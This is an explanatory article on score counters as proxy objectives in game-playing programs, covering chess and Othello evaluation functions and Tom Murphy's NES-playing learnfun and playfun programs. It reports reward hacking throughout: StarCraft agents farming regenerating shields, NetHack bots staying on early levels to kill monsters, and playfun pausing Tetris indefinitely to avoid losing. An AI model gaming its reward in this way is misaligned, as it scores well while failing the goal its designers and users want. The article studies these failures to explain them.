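# Score counters as stand-ins for winning: when game-playing programs can maximise one number and when they cannot

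## What a score counter is and why a program would chase it

A score counter is a number that a game keeps, or that anyone can read from the game's state, and that a game-playing program tries to raise. Examples include the points on an arcade screen, the number of discs of a player's colour on an Othello board, and the depth a character has reached in a dungeon. Programmers have used such numbers to guide programs since the earliest plans for computer chess, and one program for Nintendo games picks its own counters from the console's memory.

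Few of these programmers care about the number itself. They want the program to win the match or reach the last level. The *true objective* is what the player or designer wants, such as checkmate in chess. A *proxy objective* is a measurable quantity that a program maximises instead, as when a chess program tries to capture pieces. The two can be very similar. In Dots and Boxes, a pencil game in which players close squares on a grid, the player with more boxes at the end always wins. But the player with more boxes after ten moves may still lose, because giving a few boxes away is sometimes a good move.

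### Why the win is not enough

A win is a poor guide to the next move because it comes only at the end of the game, which in most games is too far ahead to calculate. Shannon (1950) estimated in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* that a typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 continuations, and a game of 40 moves gives about 10¹²⁰. A machine that calculated one of these 40-move continuations every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move.

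Some games are easier. In Nim, where players take matches from piles, a short calculation on the pile sizes shows whether the player to move can force a win, and a program that uses it plays perfectly while looking only one move ahead. Such games are the exception. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for ranking language models at ten games, and its table lists only two of them, checkers and Four in a Row, as fully solved.

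Video games have no such formula, and they move faster. *Lookahead* is how many moves or frames ahead a program simulates before it chooses. A chess program that tries each of its moves and each reply has a lookahead of two. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced software that lets programs play games for the Atari 2600, a console from 1977. Its joystick allows 18 actions and the screen changes 60 times a second, so trying every sequence of actions for one second would require simulating 18⁶⁰ steps, or about 10⁷⁵. With a budget of 100,000 steps per frame, exhaustive search reached about a third of a second ahead.

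Programs that learn by trial and error have a related problem, because they improve only if some trials turn out better than others. In NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, winning means fetching an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and getting out again. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of stories about unexpected AI behaviour, that a program can easily detect this win, but that it is too rare to teach a learner anything if nothing else earns a reward. The first recorded win by a language model came in September 2026 and took 37,140 game turns (Kenny, 2026, *An LLM Beat NetHack*). A learner rewarded only for winning would have received nothing until the last turn. The game's own score rises much sooner, so designers train programs on that.

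### Search, training and ranking

Designers use counters for three purposes, and the same number can do well at one and badly at another.

A program that searches ahead has to stop before the end of the game, so it uses an *evaluation function*, a rule that gives a number to an unfinished position. Shannon's example adds up White's pieces, with 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, then subtracts Black's and makes small corrections for weak pawns and freedom of movement. He valued the king at 200, more than all the other pieces could add up to, so that no gain in pieces outweighs checkmate. The program tries out its moves, assumes that the opponent will pick the reply that lowers the number most, and plays the move whose worst case is best. It then searches again from the new position. The piece count serves as a forecast because the side with more pieces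 tends to win, though Shannon claimed only "a kind of statistical validity" for such rules.

A learning program receives a number called a *reward* after each step and learns to accumulate it. For Atari games, Bellemare and colleagues typically take the reward from the change in score from one frame to the next, so in Space Invaders the points for a destroyed invader are the reward for destroying it. Training produces a *policy*, a rule for choosing what to do in each situation. A policy can be very bad, and one of Shannon's examples for chess is to list the legal moves in a fixed order and always play the first.

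An evaluation function forecasts winning, and even a good forecast can make a bad reward. If a chess program receives a reward for every capture, a long game with many captures and a loss at the end can earn more than a quick mate. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) reduces the problem to a player who waits a long time with no reward or penalty, passes through a halfway point that gives a reward of −1 for every step spent there, collects a large prize and goes back to waiting. A sensible player hurries through the halfway point. Suppose the designer then gives a reward of a twentieth of the prize for each step there, because the prize comes after it. If the prize is large enough and the wait long enough, the program that earns the most under this scheme stays at the halfway point forever, which is the worst possible result by the true reward.

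Researchers also use counters to rank players. Bellemare and colleagues use the Atari score to evaluate the branches of a search, train the learners and report the results. They note two difficulties with comparing scores. Each game has its own scale, so a thousand points in one game and a thousand in another are not comparable. People also often play without trying to maximise the score, so a program that outscores a person may have beaten someone who was pursuing a different goal.

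Plomecka and colleagues get round the scales by ignoring the margins of victory. They record each match as 1 for a win, a half for a draw or 0 for a loss, then fit a strength to every model so that the strengths predict who beats whom. A win by one box at Dots and Boxes counts as much as a win by ten. Other designers replace the game's counter with one of their own. *TextQuests* (2025), a test of language models on Infocom's text adventures, measures progress by checkpoints on the way to the ending, because a player can finish some of these games well short of the maximum score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* counts actions in unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. The model needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. A flawed ranking misleads its readers, but it does not change how programs play until someone uses it to train or select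 them.

### A fork in the path

A program's choice can depend on how far ahead it counts points. Suppose it reaches a fork where the left path gives 1 point immediately and then nothing, while the right path gives nothing for four steps and 10 points on the fifth. If the program counts four steps ahead, it goes left, because the left path totals 1 point and the right path 0. If it counts five steps ahead, the right path totals 10 points, so it goes right.

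Learning programs usually use a *discount factor* rather than a sharp cut-off of this kind. The discount factor, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. At the fork, the single point on the left comes at once and keeps its full value, while the 10 points on the right come four steps later and are worth 10 × γ⁴. The right path is worth more than the left when γ is above about 0.56. If γ is 0.9, the right path is worth about 6.6 and the player takes it. If γ is 0.5, it is worth only 0.625 and the player takes the single point.

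Real paths have side turnings, so suppose that each of the four steps after the fork offers a wrong turn that leads nowhere. A player that goes right and then moves at random reaches the 10 points once in 16 tries, for an average of 0.625, which is again less than 1. (This matches the result with γ at 0.5 because halving a reward at every step has the same effect on its expected value as a coin toss at every step that may end the game.) But if the player works out the first two moves and leaves only the last three to chance, the average doubles to 1.25, and going right becomes the better choice. So a program can find the 10 points by looking two moves ahead, as long as it plays out the rest at random many times and averages the results.

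Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, measured how much careful lookahead common test games need. They mapped every reachable state in 155 games, including shortened Atari games. In 104 of them, a player can earn the most possible reward by choosing, at each step, the action with the best average result if all later moves are random. A standard learning algorithm found the policy with the highest reward in 80 of these 104 games, but in only 15 of the other 51. This explains why programs are often so good at raising a counter, but not whether raising it was worthwhile.

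### Planning failure and objective failure

If the designer wants the 10 points at the fork, the player that goes left because it counts only four steps ahead has suffered a *planning failure*, a loss that occurs because the program looked too few steps ahead and that more lookahead cures. Shannon describes one in chess. In an exchange of queens, White captures first, so a program that stops to count just then records a large gain, although Black is about to capture White's queen in return. The same failure can occur over a longer period in the Atari game Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine and has to pick up a swimmer and return to the surface before the air runs out, which takes far longer than a second. The exhaustive search of Bellemare and colleagues, which looks a third of a second ahead, averaged 288 points. A method that spends its simulations on the more promising branches,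 and so looks further ahead, averaged 5,132.

Lookahead helps only with what the program can simulate, and games often contain *hidden state*, which is any fact that affects the outcome but that the player cannot see or the counter does not reflect. The opponent's cards in poker are an example. Shannon contrasts chess with Kriegspiel, a variant in which neither player sees the other's pieces. Even ordinary chess has a little hidden state if the counter only counts pieces, because the right to castle depends on whether the king and rook have moved, and two positions with identical pieces can differ in whether castling is allowed.

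In a changed version of the fork, the finishing line is at the end of the left path, the right path is a dead end with 10 points in it, and the designer wants the player to finish. The player with four steps of lookahead goes left to collect 1 point and finishes by luck. The player with five steps goes right, collects the 10 points and never finishes. This is an *objective failure*, a loss that occurs because the number being maximised is higher for the wrong outcome. More lookahead does not fix it and can make it worse, as it does here. Losses caused by a badly chosen discount factor are also objective failures. At the original fork, with γ at 0.5, a player can see all five steps and still go left, because the discounted total it maximises is higher on that side.

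Stronger learning can cause the same problem as longer lookahead. *CheatBench* (2026), a test of cheating by AI agents, cites 2022 measurements by Pan and colleagues across four domains. In these, stronger optimisation could raise the proxy reward while performance on the intended objective fell.

*Reward hacking* usually means getting a high proxy score through behaviour that does badly on the true objective. Mikayel Samvelyan, who helped design a set of StarCraft II battles for learning programs, described an example to Dharna and colleagues. The designers wanted the programs to destroy the enemy army, and rewarded them for damaging the enemy's health or shields. Some enemy units have shields that grow back, so the programs learned to leave those units alive, wait for the shields to recover and damage the shields again. This earned more reward than winning the battle quickly.

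Convention partly determines how badly a program must do before its behaviour counts as reward hacking. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) later proposed a threshold, under which a program is reward hacking only if it earns less true reward than some base policy, such as the way people ordinarily behave in the same task.

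Chasing a game's score is one case of a wider pattern called *Goodhart's law*, after the economist Charles Goodhart, in which a measure tends to stop tracking what it measured once people make it a target. NetHack's score goes up for killing monsters, collecting gold and descending through the dungeon, all of which normally happen on the way to a win. But Dharna and colleagues report that many of the high-scoring programs in a 2021 competition stayed on the early levels and killed monsters there.

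## Nintendo games: a program that makes numbers in memory go up

NetHack's developers decided what its score would count, but in *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (2013), Tom Murphy left that decision to a program. He recorded about a minute of himself playing a game on the Nintendo Entertainment System (NES), a 1980s home console. His first program, learnfun, searched the recording for numbers in the console's memory that tended to go up. His second, playfun, looked for button presses that would make those numbers go up further. Neither program had any information about the rules, the picture or the sound.

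The paper appeared on 1 April at SIGBOVIK, a conference for joke papers, but the programs are real and Murphy released their source code. He tuned them on Super Mario Bros., ran them on six other games with the same settings, and reported the results for every game he tried, including those the programs played badly.

### Which numbers go up

The console has 2,048 bytes of general-purpose memory, each holding a number from 0 to 255, and games usually store each important fact at a fixed location. In Super Mario Bros., one byte holds the number of lives, another the world, and another the level within that world. Learnfun relies on the assumption that winning always makes some value increase, as when the score grows or Mario moves to the right.

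A single byte is often not enough to measure progress. The level after 1-4 (world 1, level 4) is 2-1, so the level number falls from 4 to 1 even though the player has advanced. Murphy's solution is a *lexicographic ordering*, which compares lists of numbers the way a dictionary compares words. It compares the worlds first, and the levels only if the worlds are equal, so 2-1 comes after 1-4 and 1-4 comes after 1-3. The same method handles scores that are too large for one byte. It can also combine separate values into one measure of progress, such as the world, then the level, then the screen, then Mario's position on the screen.

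Learnfun builds an ordering one byte at a time. It starts with an empty list, looks for bytes that never decrease from one frame to the next and increase at least once, and adds one of them at random. For the second byte it applies the same test, but only to neighbouring frames in which the first byte stayed the same, because the first byte already determines the order of the other pairs. The level number can therefore fall when the world number rises. Learnfun continues until no remaining byte passes the test.

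Murphy found that a single ordering did not work. The random choice can pick a nearly useless byte, such as the high byte of the score, which might go up only once in the whole recording. Over a whole recording, the test also excludes some of the best numbers, such as Mario's horizontal position, which falls whenever he steps back to get round an obstacle. One ordering that learnfun made from all 4,000 frames of Murphy's Mario recording used 43 bytes and was still poor. It stayed flat for long stretches, and its smooth rises came between levels, when the game ignores the controller and probably only timers are running.

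Learnfun makes many orderings from different sets of frames in the recording. It makes 50 from the whole recording, three from each tenth of it, and others from frames spaced 100, 250 or 1,000 apart. Mario may never step back within a single tenth, so his position can qualify for an ordering there. If the frames are far apart, a short step back can fall between two of them without ruling his position out. Murphy thought the orderings from every hundredth frame were the best, judging by graphs, because they rose steadily over the whole recording, though they were noisy from one frame to the next.

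Each ordering then gets a weight. Learnfun lists all the different values that the ordering takes during the recording and sorts them from lowest to highest. It gives every frame a fraction *f* between 0 and 1 according to where its value stands in that list. The weight is the sum of all the changes in *f* from frame to frame, and since everything in between cancels out, this comes to

weight = *f*(last frame) − *f*(first frame).

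An ordering that climbs from 0.05 to 0.95 gets a weight of 0.9. One that starts at 0.9 and ends at 0.3 would get −0.6, but learnfun replaces negative weights with 0, so that ordering has no effect.

To compare two moments in a game, playfun adds the weights of the orderings that went up and, in most comparisons, subtracts the weights of those that went down. The size of the change makes no difference, so an extra 10 points can count as much as an extra 1,000.

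### Searching for button presses

Playfun runs the game in an emulator, a program that imitates the console. Playfun can save the game's state, try some button presses, read the memory and go back to the saved state. The same presses from the same state always have the same result, so a good sequence will work again when playfun repeats it.

Murphy first tried the simplest possible search. The controller has eight buttons, which gives 256 combinations for each frame. The program tried every combination for one frame, kept the one with the best score and moved on to the next frame. At best, Mario twitched in place, because pressing buttons for a sixtieth of a second rarely changes anything. To get over a tall pipe, for example, the player has to hold the jump button for 40 to 50 frames in a row.

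He then cut his own recording into 10-frame chunks, which he called *motifs*, and had the program choose among them, with more weight on the common ones. Many were as simple as holding right, or holding right and jump. Mario now moved through the level, but he jumped too weakly and avoided enemies only by luck. Once Mario is running at a nearby enemy, or has started a jump too short to clear a pit, his death is unavoidable. But the memory changes little until the game sends him back to an earlier point in the level, so a program that scores only the next 10 frames can't detect the danger in time.

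Chess programs avoid this by judging a move by the positions it leads to, and Murphy did something similar. Playfun keeps 40 *futures*, planned sequences of button presses between 50 and 800 frames long, or up to about 13 seconds. In each round it takes the first 10 frames of each future as a candidate for the next move. It tries each candidate followed by each of the 40 futures, and picks the candidate with the best total over the futures that raise the numbers. It can ignore the other futures when choosing a move because it does not have to carry them out later.

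Playfun also ranks the futures by how well they did when played after each of the candidates. It throws out the five worst and replaces seven other poor ones with altered copies of the best, so good plans carry over from round to round. The process can take 1,600 simulated stretches of play for each sixth of a second of the final game. On a fast desktop computer, an hour of computation produced about 16 seconds of play.

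During development, all the futures sometimes ended up with no button presses. The memory contains a frame counter and a marker for the position in the music, and both rise while Mario stands still, so the program counted waiting as progress. Murphy capped the weight of any one motif and kept some futures completely random. These changes stopped the futures from becoming identical but left both counters in the objective.

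Murphy's last addition was backtracking. Now and then playfun returns to a state several hundred frames back and tries to improve on what it did from there. It tests random presses, the old presses with left and right swapped, and the old presses with some removed. It keeps a replacement only if it scores higher under the same orderings, so backtracking lets playfun try again without changing its objective. Murphy wrote that the only risk was that the objective might be bad, and he assumed it was good.

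### The coin ledge

Playfun cleared level 1-1 of Super Mario Bros. every time, sometimes in ways that few people would try. In one scene, Mario bounces off a Goomba, a small walking enemy, and rises towards the feet of a second Goomba in the air. Touching an enemy from below normally kills him. But his jump peaks just before they touch, and the game treats any contact while Mario is moving downward as a stomp. The second Goomba dies, and the extra bounce carries him up to a platform he could not otherwise reach.

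Level 1-2 was much harder. It has a low passage with enemies coming out of it, followed by a ledge that holds four coins and ends in a wall. The way forward is below the ledge, among more enemies. Mario jumped up, took the coins and then kept jumping against the wall until time ran out. Small bugs in the game let the screen scroll slightly as he jumped, so several numbers kept rising, along with the frame counter and the music marker.

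This looks like a planning failure, since the coins come immediately and the dead end matters only later, and Murphy treated it as one. He spent about six weekends and thousands of processor hours on it. He wrote backtracking specifically for this ledge, and included the swap of left and right in the hope that Mario would walk off, but none of this worked. One run, with 50 futures and extra backtracking, took about a thousand processor hours, and Mario still reached the ledge, collected the coins and died when the time ran out. The program eventually lost all its lives, restarted the game and returned to the same ledge.

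While that run was going, Murphy noticed a bug in how learnfun calculated the weights. The code treated *f* as 0 before the first frame, so the weight was in effect *f*(last frame), and an ordering that started high got credit for a rise that never happened. An ordering that fell from 0.9 to 0.3 got a weight of 0.3 when it should have got 0, so orderings that had gone down as Murphy made progress were helping to choose Mario's moves. After the fix, Mario took the coins, jumped back down almost immediately and finished the level on the first try. He finished it in each of about three attempts with the new version.

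The objective was therefore the main cause of the failure. Murphy describes no change to the search between the failed run and the successful one, so the search could already find the way off the ledge, but the faulty weights gave it a lower score than staying there. A handful of runs is not much evidence, and some older versions had also got past the ledge, probably by luck. Murphy also reports adding more futures rather than longer ones, so he may never have tested whether looking a minute ahead would have been enough. After this result, he came to think that a simpler search might be enough and that learnfun needed better ways to make and weigh its orderings.

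Right after this success, Mario jumped into the first pit of level 1-3. Murphy thought this happened because dying there sets Mario back only one screen, the objective doesn't include the number of lives, and the other futures were probably getting nowhere. He thought the level needed more futures. If so, this was mostly a planning failure. Crossing the pit would have raised the numbers more than dying did, so the program would have done so if it had found the right button presses.

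The objective gave no value to lives, which reduced the penalty for the mistake, but this was partly a result of playfun's short lookahead. When the last life goes, the game ends and the world number returns to the start, which is a large loss by learnfun's measure. Playfun looks at most 13 seconds ahead, so it cannot detect that loss while it has lives to spare. Its behaviour in other games fits this explanation. In Bubble Bobble it wasted its first lives and played more carefully on the last one. Scimeca, in *‘Playfun’ is an artificial intelligence that kicks butt at old Nintendo games*, describes the same change in Gradius, a space shooter that Murphy tried later. Playfun would not have treated its last life differently if the objective gave it no reason to stay alive.

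### Five more games

Hudson's Adventure Island is another game about running to the right, and playfun beat several of its levels. The hero, Master Higgins, ran into rocks until his health was almost gone and avoided damage after that. He also jumped into holes, probably for the same reason Mario did, and lost his last life by jumping into a skull surrounded by fireballs. The end of the game was close enough by then for the futures to reach, so playfun probably had no good sequence ready in time, though Murphy does not discuss this.

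In Pac-Man, the failure is easier to trace to planning. The player clears a maze of dots while avoiding ghosts, and every dot adds to the score. Playfun was very good at avoiding the ghosts and at one point slipped in and out of a tiny gap between two of them, but it died on the first level with 13 dots left. Pac-Man was so far from the remaining dots that none of the futures Playfun tried reached one. Playfun had no other number to raise, so it ran him into the ghosts. Murphy thought a good planner could probably solve the game with the score as its only objective.

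The Karate Kid begins with a tournament in which the player has to bring down the health of four opponents. Learnfun can only record values that go up, so it missed the opponent's health, the most important number in the game. Murphy's recording lasted 1,644 frames and covered the first two fights. Playfun went further and reached the final, after using up all its special kicks on the weakest opponents. It lost when both fighters reached zero health at the same moment, because the game awards ties to the computer.

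It is hard to blame this loss entirely on either the short lookahead or the objective. A program that looked ahead to the end of each fight would probably find some number that rises after a win, and it might then save its kicks. Until the fight ends, though, a punch that lands gets much the same score under the objective as one that misses. Murphy suggested letting each byte in an ordering count either up or down, but he recognised the risk that learnfun could then find a pattern in almost any short recording.

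Playfun did better at Bubble Bobble than Murphy expected. The player controls a dinosaur that traps monsters in bubbles and pops them, and each level fits on a single screen, so there is no direction to travel in. Murphy stopped recording at the start of level 4, and playfun reached level 5 before he ended the search. Early on it died often, because respawning was a quick way to move the dinosaur to the corner of the screen.

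On its last life, when things looked bad, playfun pressed START and left the game paused for about a thousand frames. START was among the motifs because Murphy had pressed it twice to begin the game. The music marker probably kept rising during the pause, so this counted as modest progress. This fault in the objective gave the search the extra time it needed, as each round replaced the worst futures with new ones until one of them did well. Playfun then resumed the game and killed three monsters in quick succession.

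The fifth additional game, Color a Dinosaur, has no goal that Murphy could find beyond filling in pictures. Playfun coloured two dinosaurs more or less at random. Learnfun will find rising numbers in a recording of any game, even one that nobody can win or lose, so this result does not show a fault in the lookahead or the objective.

### The Tetris pause

In Tetris the player stacks falling pieces, and each completed row disappears. Playfun began by going in and out of the menu for several seconds. It then placed the pieces so badly that Murphy called the result worse than random, and it completed no rows. Just before the next piece would have ended the game, it paused and never resumed.

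Murphy suspected that the bad stacking came from the few points that the game gives for placing a piece. These points come from holding the down button to speed up a piece, not from the main scoring formula. According to negative-seven's *Nintendo NES Tetris bugs and mechanics explained*, that formula gives 0 points for no lines, 40 for one and 1,200 for four, multiplied by the level number plus one. A piece counter in memory could have had the same effect as the small awards. *Applying Artificial Intelligence to Nintendo Tetris* describes this counter, which goes up by one with each new piece, wherever the last one landed. Murphy deliberately avoided checking which bytes his orderings used in any game, so there is no way to tell which number mattered more.

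Readers of LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, argued about the result in a 2013 thread, *NES-game playing AI*. One attributed the missing lines to short lookahead, saying that the program gained points by placing pieces and did not search far enough to find that lines were worth more. The lookahead was indeed short. Listfist's *Tetris*, a table of the game's speeds, gives 48 frames per row at level 0. At that speed, a piece takes 960 frames to fall 20 rows, and playfun's longest future was 800 frames. Unless a future included holding the down button, it could end before even one piece had landed on an empty board, and a line takes at least three pieces.

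The part about points is less convincing, because playfun's comparisons ignore how much a number rises. Even if a future completed a line, the extra points might count for no more than the points for dropping a piece. A better reason to expect lines from a longer lookahead is that completing them makes room. Without them the board fills up and the game ends, so playfun can keep the score rising for several minutes only by completing lines. By that reasoning, the missing lines were a planning failure.

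A better evaluation function can do the same job with much less lookahead. *Applying Artificial Intelligence to Nintendo Tetris* describes a program of this kind, written in 2014. Biggieblog's *Looking Beyond the NES Tetris Game Crash* quotes the programmer's estimate that it would place about 2.9 billion pieces on average before a run of pieces that was impossible to survive ended the game.

Another reader in the thread replied that the pause was a separate matter and would have persisted even if the program had searched deeply enough to make lines. This can be tested against the game's code. A game of NES Tetris ends when the next piece has no room to appear. On a board where this will happen whatever the player does, the program has two choices. It can resume and lose, which returns the game to its opening screens and resets the score when a new game starts, or it can stay paused, which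 keeps the score and lets any idle counters rise. Looking ten times as far ahead does not add a third choice, so on such a board the reply is right and the pause is a failure of the program's objective.

Deeper search would still make a difference, because a program that cleared lines would seldom reach such a board. One that played as well as the 2014 program would have no reason to pause permanently until billions of pieces had fallen. An extremely long lookahead might even favour resuming, because the player can start again after a loss. If the search extended far enough for a new game to overtake the old score, resuming would score higher than waiting. The claim in the thread therefore holds for any lookahead shorter than about a whole game.

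Another possible fix is to remove the idle counters. In *Bot that plays NES games by making numbers go higher*, a discussion among people who use emulators to build perfect playthroughs, Patashu suggested giving less weight to numbers that go up no matter what, but noted that some of them may stop rising while a character is dying, which would make them a useful warning. In Tetris the fix might not work. Without the idle counters, a paused game would score 0, but a lost game would score less than 0 in any comparison that subtracts falling numbers, so the program would still prefer to pause. When playfun chooses its next 10 frames, however, it counts only the futures that go up, so pausing and losing could tie and the program might resume by chance.

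Murphy's instructions for the software from August 2013, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, suggest taking away the pause button by editing the recording so that START appears for only one frame, at the very beginning. He called the button an annoyance and added that a program that pauses a lot "probably has no idea what it's doing, anyway". But he also noted that pausing sometimes helps when all the futures are bad, and left readers to decide whether the edit was cheating. With the edit, playfun would have lost at Tetris with about the same score, because the game was already lost when it paused.

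### Later programs

Murphy continued the project and reported, in the abstract of a 2013 talk at the Strange Loop conference, that the method ran on dozens of games without modification, with results ranging from impressive to "hilariously bad". The Legend of Zelda was one of the bad ones. Scimeca points out that the game has no score counter and that its victory conditions are harder to express in numbers than those of Gradius.

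Some programmers were unimpressed, because hand-built programs already did better. In the thread that Patashu started, members compared playfun with BisqBot, an older program that got several worlds into Super Mario Bros. when playfun had reached only level 1-3. BisqBot's author had programmed it to treat moving right and collecting power-ups as good and dying as bad. Defenders of playfun replied that nobody had programmed anything about Mario into it, so it could also try other games.

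The most successful later work still uses search but no longer tries to learn the objective. Antithesis, a software testing company, uses old games to demonstrate its system, which saves states, tries random inputs and returns to promising places. Antithesis (2024) lists Super Mario Bros., Zelda, Gradius and Tetris among the games the system can beat. In Super Mario Bros., the system gets only Mario's horizontal and vertical position and the level he is on, not the coins, frame counter or music marker. Antithesis reports that it needs about 45 minutes to beat the game on a workstation processor from 2018.

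The system also uses its numbers differently. According to Antithesis' *What's the hardest part of the original NES Castlevania?*, it tracks which parts of the game it has explored and starts new attempts from the parts it has explored least. It prefers states with more time left on the clock and the hero at full health. Such a program would be much less likely to get stuck at a dead end like the coin ledge, because the more attempts it made there, the more likely it would be to start the next one somewhere else.

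People still have to decide what information to give the program. For Gradius, Antithesis supplied the power-ups, the weapons, the positions of the ship and the screen, and a way to recognise the animation that plays when the ship is destroyed. Recognising the animation gives a direct signal of death, which Murphy's objective never had. Zelda was harder because the player can explore in any direction and must find several special items. Antithesis counts 128 outdoor screens and more than 230 dungeon rooms in Zelda, and contrasts this with Mario, where nearly all progress runs along one line. For Tetris, Antithesis ran 32 copies of the original, unmodified game at a time in the emulator that Murphy had used.

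This approach depends on being able to rewind the game. A program that must play in real time, without simulating what comes next, needs a policy that already works in places it has never seen. *Stack more levels* (2026) notes that it was still unclear whether any program could do this reliably in Super Mario Bros. Its experiments produced programs that play unseen levels well, mostly by training them on more levels.

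## Othello and chess: counting pieces

Murphy's program had to guess which numbers in a game mattered, but in Othello the player with more discs at the end wins. Yet a program that maximises its disc count after every move plays very badly, while chess programs that count pieces in much the same way can play well.

Othello is played on an 8×8 board with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. The game starts with two discs of each colour on the four central squares. On each turn, a player places a disc so that an unbroken straight line of the opponent's discs lies between the new disc and another of the player's own, then flips the discs in between to their own colour. A player must pass if they have no such move, and may not pass otherwise. The game ends when neither player can move, usually because the board is full after 60 moves.

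A move that turns over *k* discs improves the player's disc difference by 2*k* + 1, because the new disc adds one and each disc that changes sides adds two. A player who is 5 discs behind and turns over 5 is then 6 ahead.

### A lead of thirty discs

*A World-Championship-Level Othello Program* (Rosenbloom, 1981) describes Iago, a program that took Rosenbloom about five months of work. Before he started, he had played about ten games of Othello, all against a very weak program that used what he called the maximum disc strategy, taking as many discs as it could on every move.

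Maximising the disc difference in Othello is very easy to program. Norvig's *othello.lisp* (1991), the code for a textbook on AI programming, includes a version that tries each legal move on a copy of the board, subtracts the opponent's discs from its own, and plays the move with the highest result. It uses the disc difference as its evaluation function and looks ahead one move.

In January 1981, at a tournament for Othello programs in Santa Cruz, Iago played a program called The Moor. After 30 moves, halfway through the game, The Moor led by 32 discs to 2, but Iago won 51 to 13.

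One reason is that Iago could take the discs back. The other is *mobility*, a player's freedom in choosing moves. Every move in Othello must capture at least one disc, so a player who owns nearly all the discs has few left to capture. The Moor could only move where it could trap one of Iago's few discs, while Iago had 32 possible targets. Iago kept The Moor's choice of moves small and, where possible, left it only bad ones, which it had to play because it could not pass.

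Rosenbloom thought The Moor was probably not playing a pure maximum disc strategy, so the game illustrates the problem but is not a clean test of it. Still, The Moor took discs greedily enough for the game to show how little a large lead is worth in the middle of the game. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, the number of discs decides the game but changes too quickly to be easy to evaluate.

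### Corners, small numbers and stable discs

An obvious improvement is to weight some squares more than others. Norvig's table gives 120 points for a disc in a corner and 3 for a disc in the centre. It subtracts 40 points for a disc on the square diagonally next to a corner, which players call an x-square. Nobody can recapture a corner, and a disc on an x-square nearly always lets the opponent take the corner beside it.

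An early version of Iago used weights of this kind at a tournament in June 1980. It won three games, drew one and lost one against the other programs, but lost to both human players. Hiroshi Inoue, the world champion at the time, beat it 43 to 21. The weights took no account of who would be able to move, and near the end of that game Iago had no legal move while Inoue played six times in a row, taking two corners.

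Fixed weights also become outdated during a game. Once a player has taken a corner, a disc next to it no longer helps the opponent capture that corner. Norvig wrote a second version of his function that drops the penalty for discs next to an occupied corner.

Since owning many discs restricts a player's moves, a program could also try to own as few as possible until late in the game. Rosenbloom had not tried this himself, but he gave a position in which it fails. Black has 7 discs and White has 39, so a program that prefers fewer discs would rate Black far ahead. But Black must move next and has only two legal moves, both of which let White take a corner. The strategy also risks losing every disc, which loses the game. Two of the 77 Santa Cruz games with surviving records ended this way, 56 to 0 and 42 to 0.

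A more reliable number is the count of *stable discs*, discs that the opponent can never turn over. To turn a disc over, the opponent needs one of their own discs on one side of it and an empty square on the other, along the same horizontal, vertical or diagonal line. A corner disc has the edge of the board on one side of it along every line, so it is always stable. The opponent can turn over any other edge disc only along that edge, so an edge disc next to a stable disc of its own colour is also stable. Stability therefore tends to spread outwards from the corners.

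A player's number of stable discs never falls, which is the property learnfun searched for in the console's memory. Here a player has good reason to increase the number, because stable discs count towards the final result and a player with 33 of them on the 64-square board has already won.

A player can still lose by gaining stable discs, because the opponent may gain more. In the first game of the 1980 world championship, Takuya Mimura took a corner at move 50, which made his discs down one side of the board stable. The move also let his opponent, Jonathan Cerf, make discs stable along two other sides and take a corner of his own. Cerf won 44 to 20. In its game against The Moor, Iago played on x-squares three times, each time sacrificing a corner for a better position.

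The version of Iago that won at Santa Cruz combined stability with mobility. If *n* is the number of the move, its evaluation function was

evaluation = (312 + 6.24*n*) × edge stability + 36 × internal stability + *c*(*n*) × current mobility + 99 × potential mobility,

where *c*(*n*) is 50 + 2*n* up to move 25 and 75 + *n* after that. Each of the four components ranges from −1,000 to 1,000. Edge stability covers the corners and edges, and internal stability covers the rest of the board. Potential mobility measures features that tend to produce moves later, such as the number of the opponent's discs that are next to empty squares. The disc difference does not appear in the formula.

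Current mobility compares the moves open to the two players, counting double any square open to only one of them. If Iago's count is *p* and the opponent's is *o*, the component is 1,000 × (*p* − *o*)/(*p* + *o* + 2), with the fractional part dropped. A lead of 4 to 1 gives 428, while the larger lead of 15 to 11 gives only 142. Rosenbloom chose this form because an extra move matters more when moves are scarce.

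This measure was also imperfect, because it counted bad moves as well as good ones. Against Aldaron, which finished second, Iago had 11 legal moves at move 42, but seven of them immediately gave up a corner. Iago's evaluation had been positive until move 40 and then dropped sharply. Aldaron had a certain win by 34 to 30 until it made a mistake on move 59, and Iago won by that score instead. Rosenbloom admitted that in some sense Iago had won the tournament by a fluke, though it also won an unofficial rematch, 40 to 24.

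### The same count at the end of the game

The disc difference is only a forecast earlier in the game, but it is exact after the last move, when no disc can be recaptured. From about move 48, Iago could search every possible continuation to the end of the game, and it went back to counting discs in those final positions. Norvig's program uses the same disc-counting function for its maximum disc strategy in the middle of the game and to determine the winner at the end.

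Iago could solve these endings in two ways. It could look for the largest winning margin, or it could label every ending as a win, a draw or a loss and look for any win. The second method worked slightly earlier, from about move 46, because the program could stop as soon as it found one winning move and did not have to compare large wins with small ones. The margin still mattered for breaking ties in tournaments and for players' ratings. (The choice between more points and more wins has larger consequences in Go.)

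Strictly speaking, the maximum disc strategy suffers from a planning failure. A program that could search from the first move to the last would play perfectly with the disc difference as its only measure. But the search has to reach the end of the game. A program that searches six moves ahead from move 30 stops at move 36, when most of the discs can still change colour. That far from the end, the strategy behaves like an objective failure, because maximising the disc difference leads to the wrong moves and a little more lookahead may not help.

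Complete search was far beyond the computers of 1981. Iago examined about 10,000 final positions for each move and looked 6.3 moves ahead on average, counting each player's turn as one move. In *Othello is Solved*, Takizawa (2023) used a supercomputer to work out the results of about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares. Each position took about a billion steps of search on average, even with a strong program choosing which moves to examine first.

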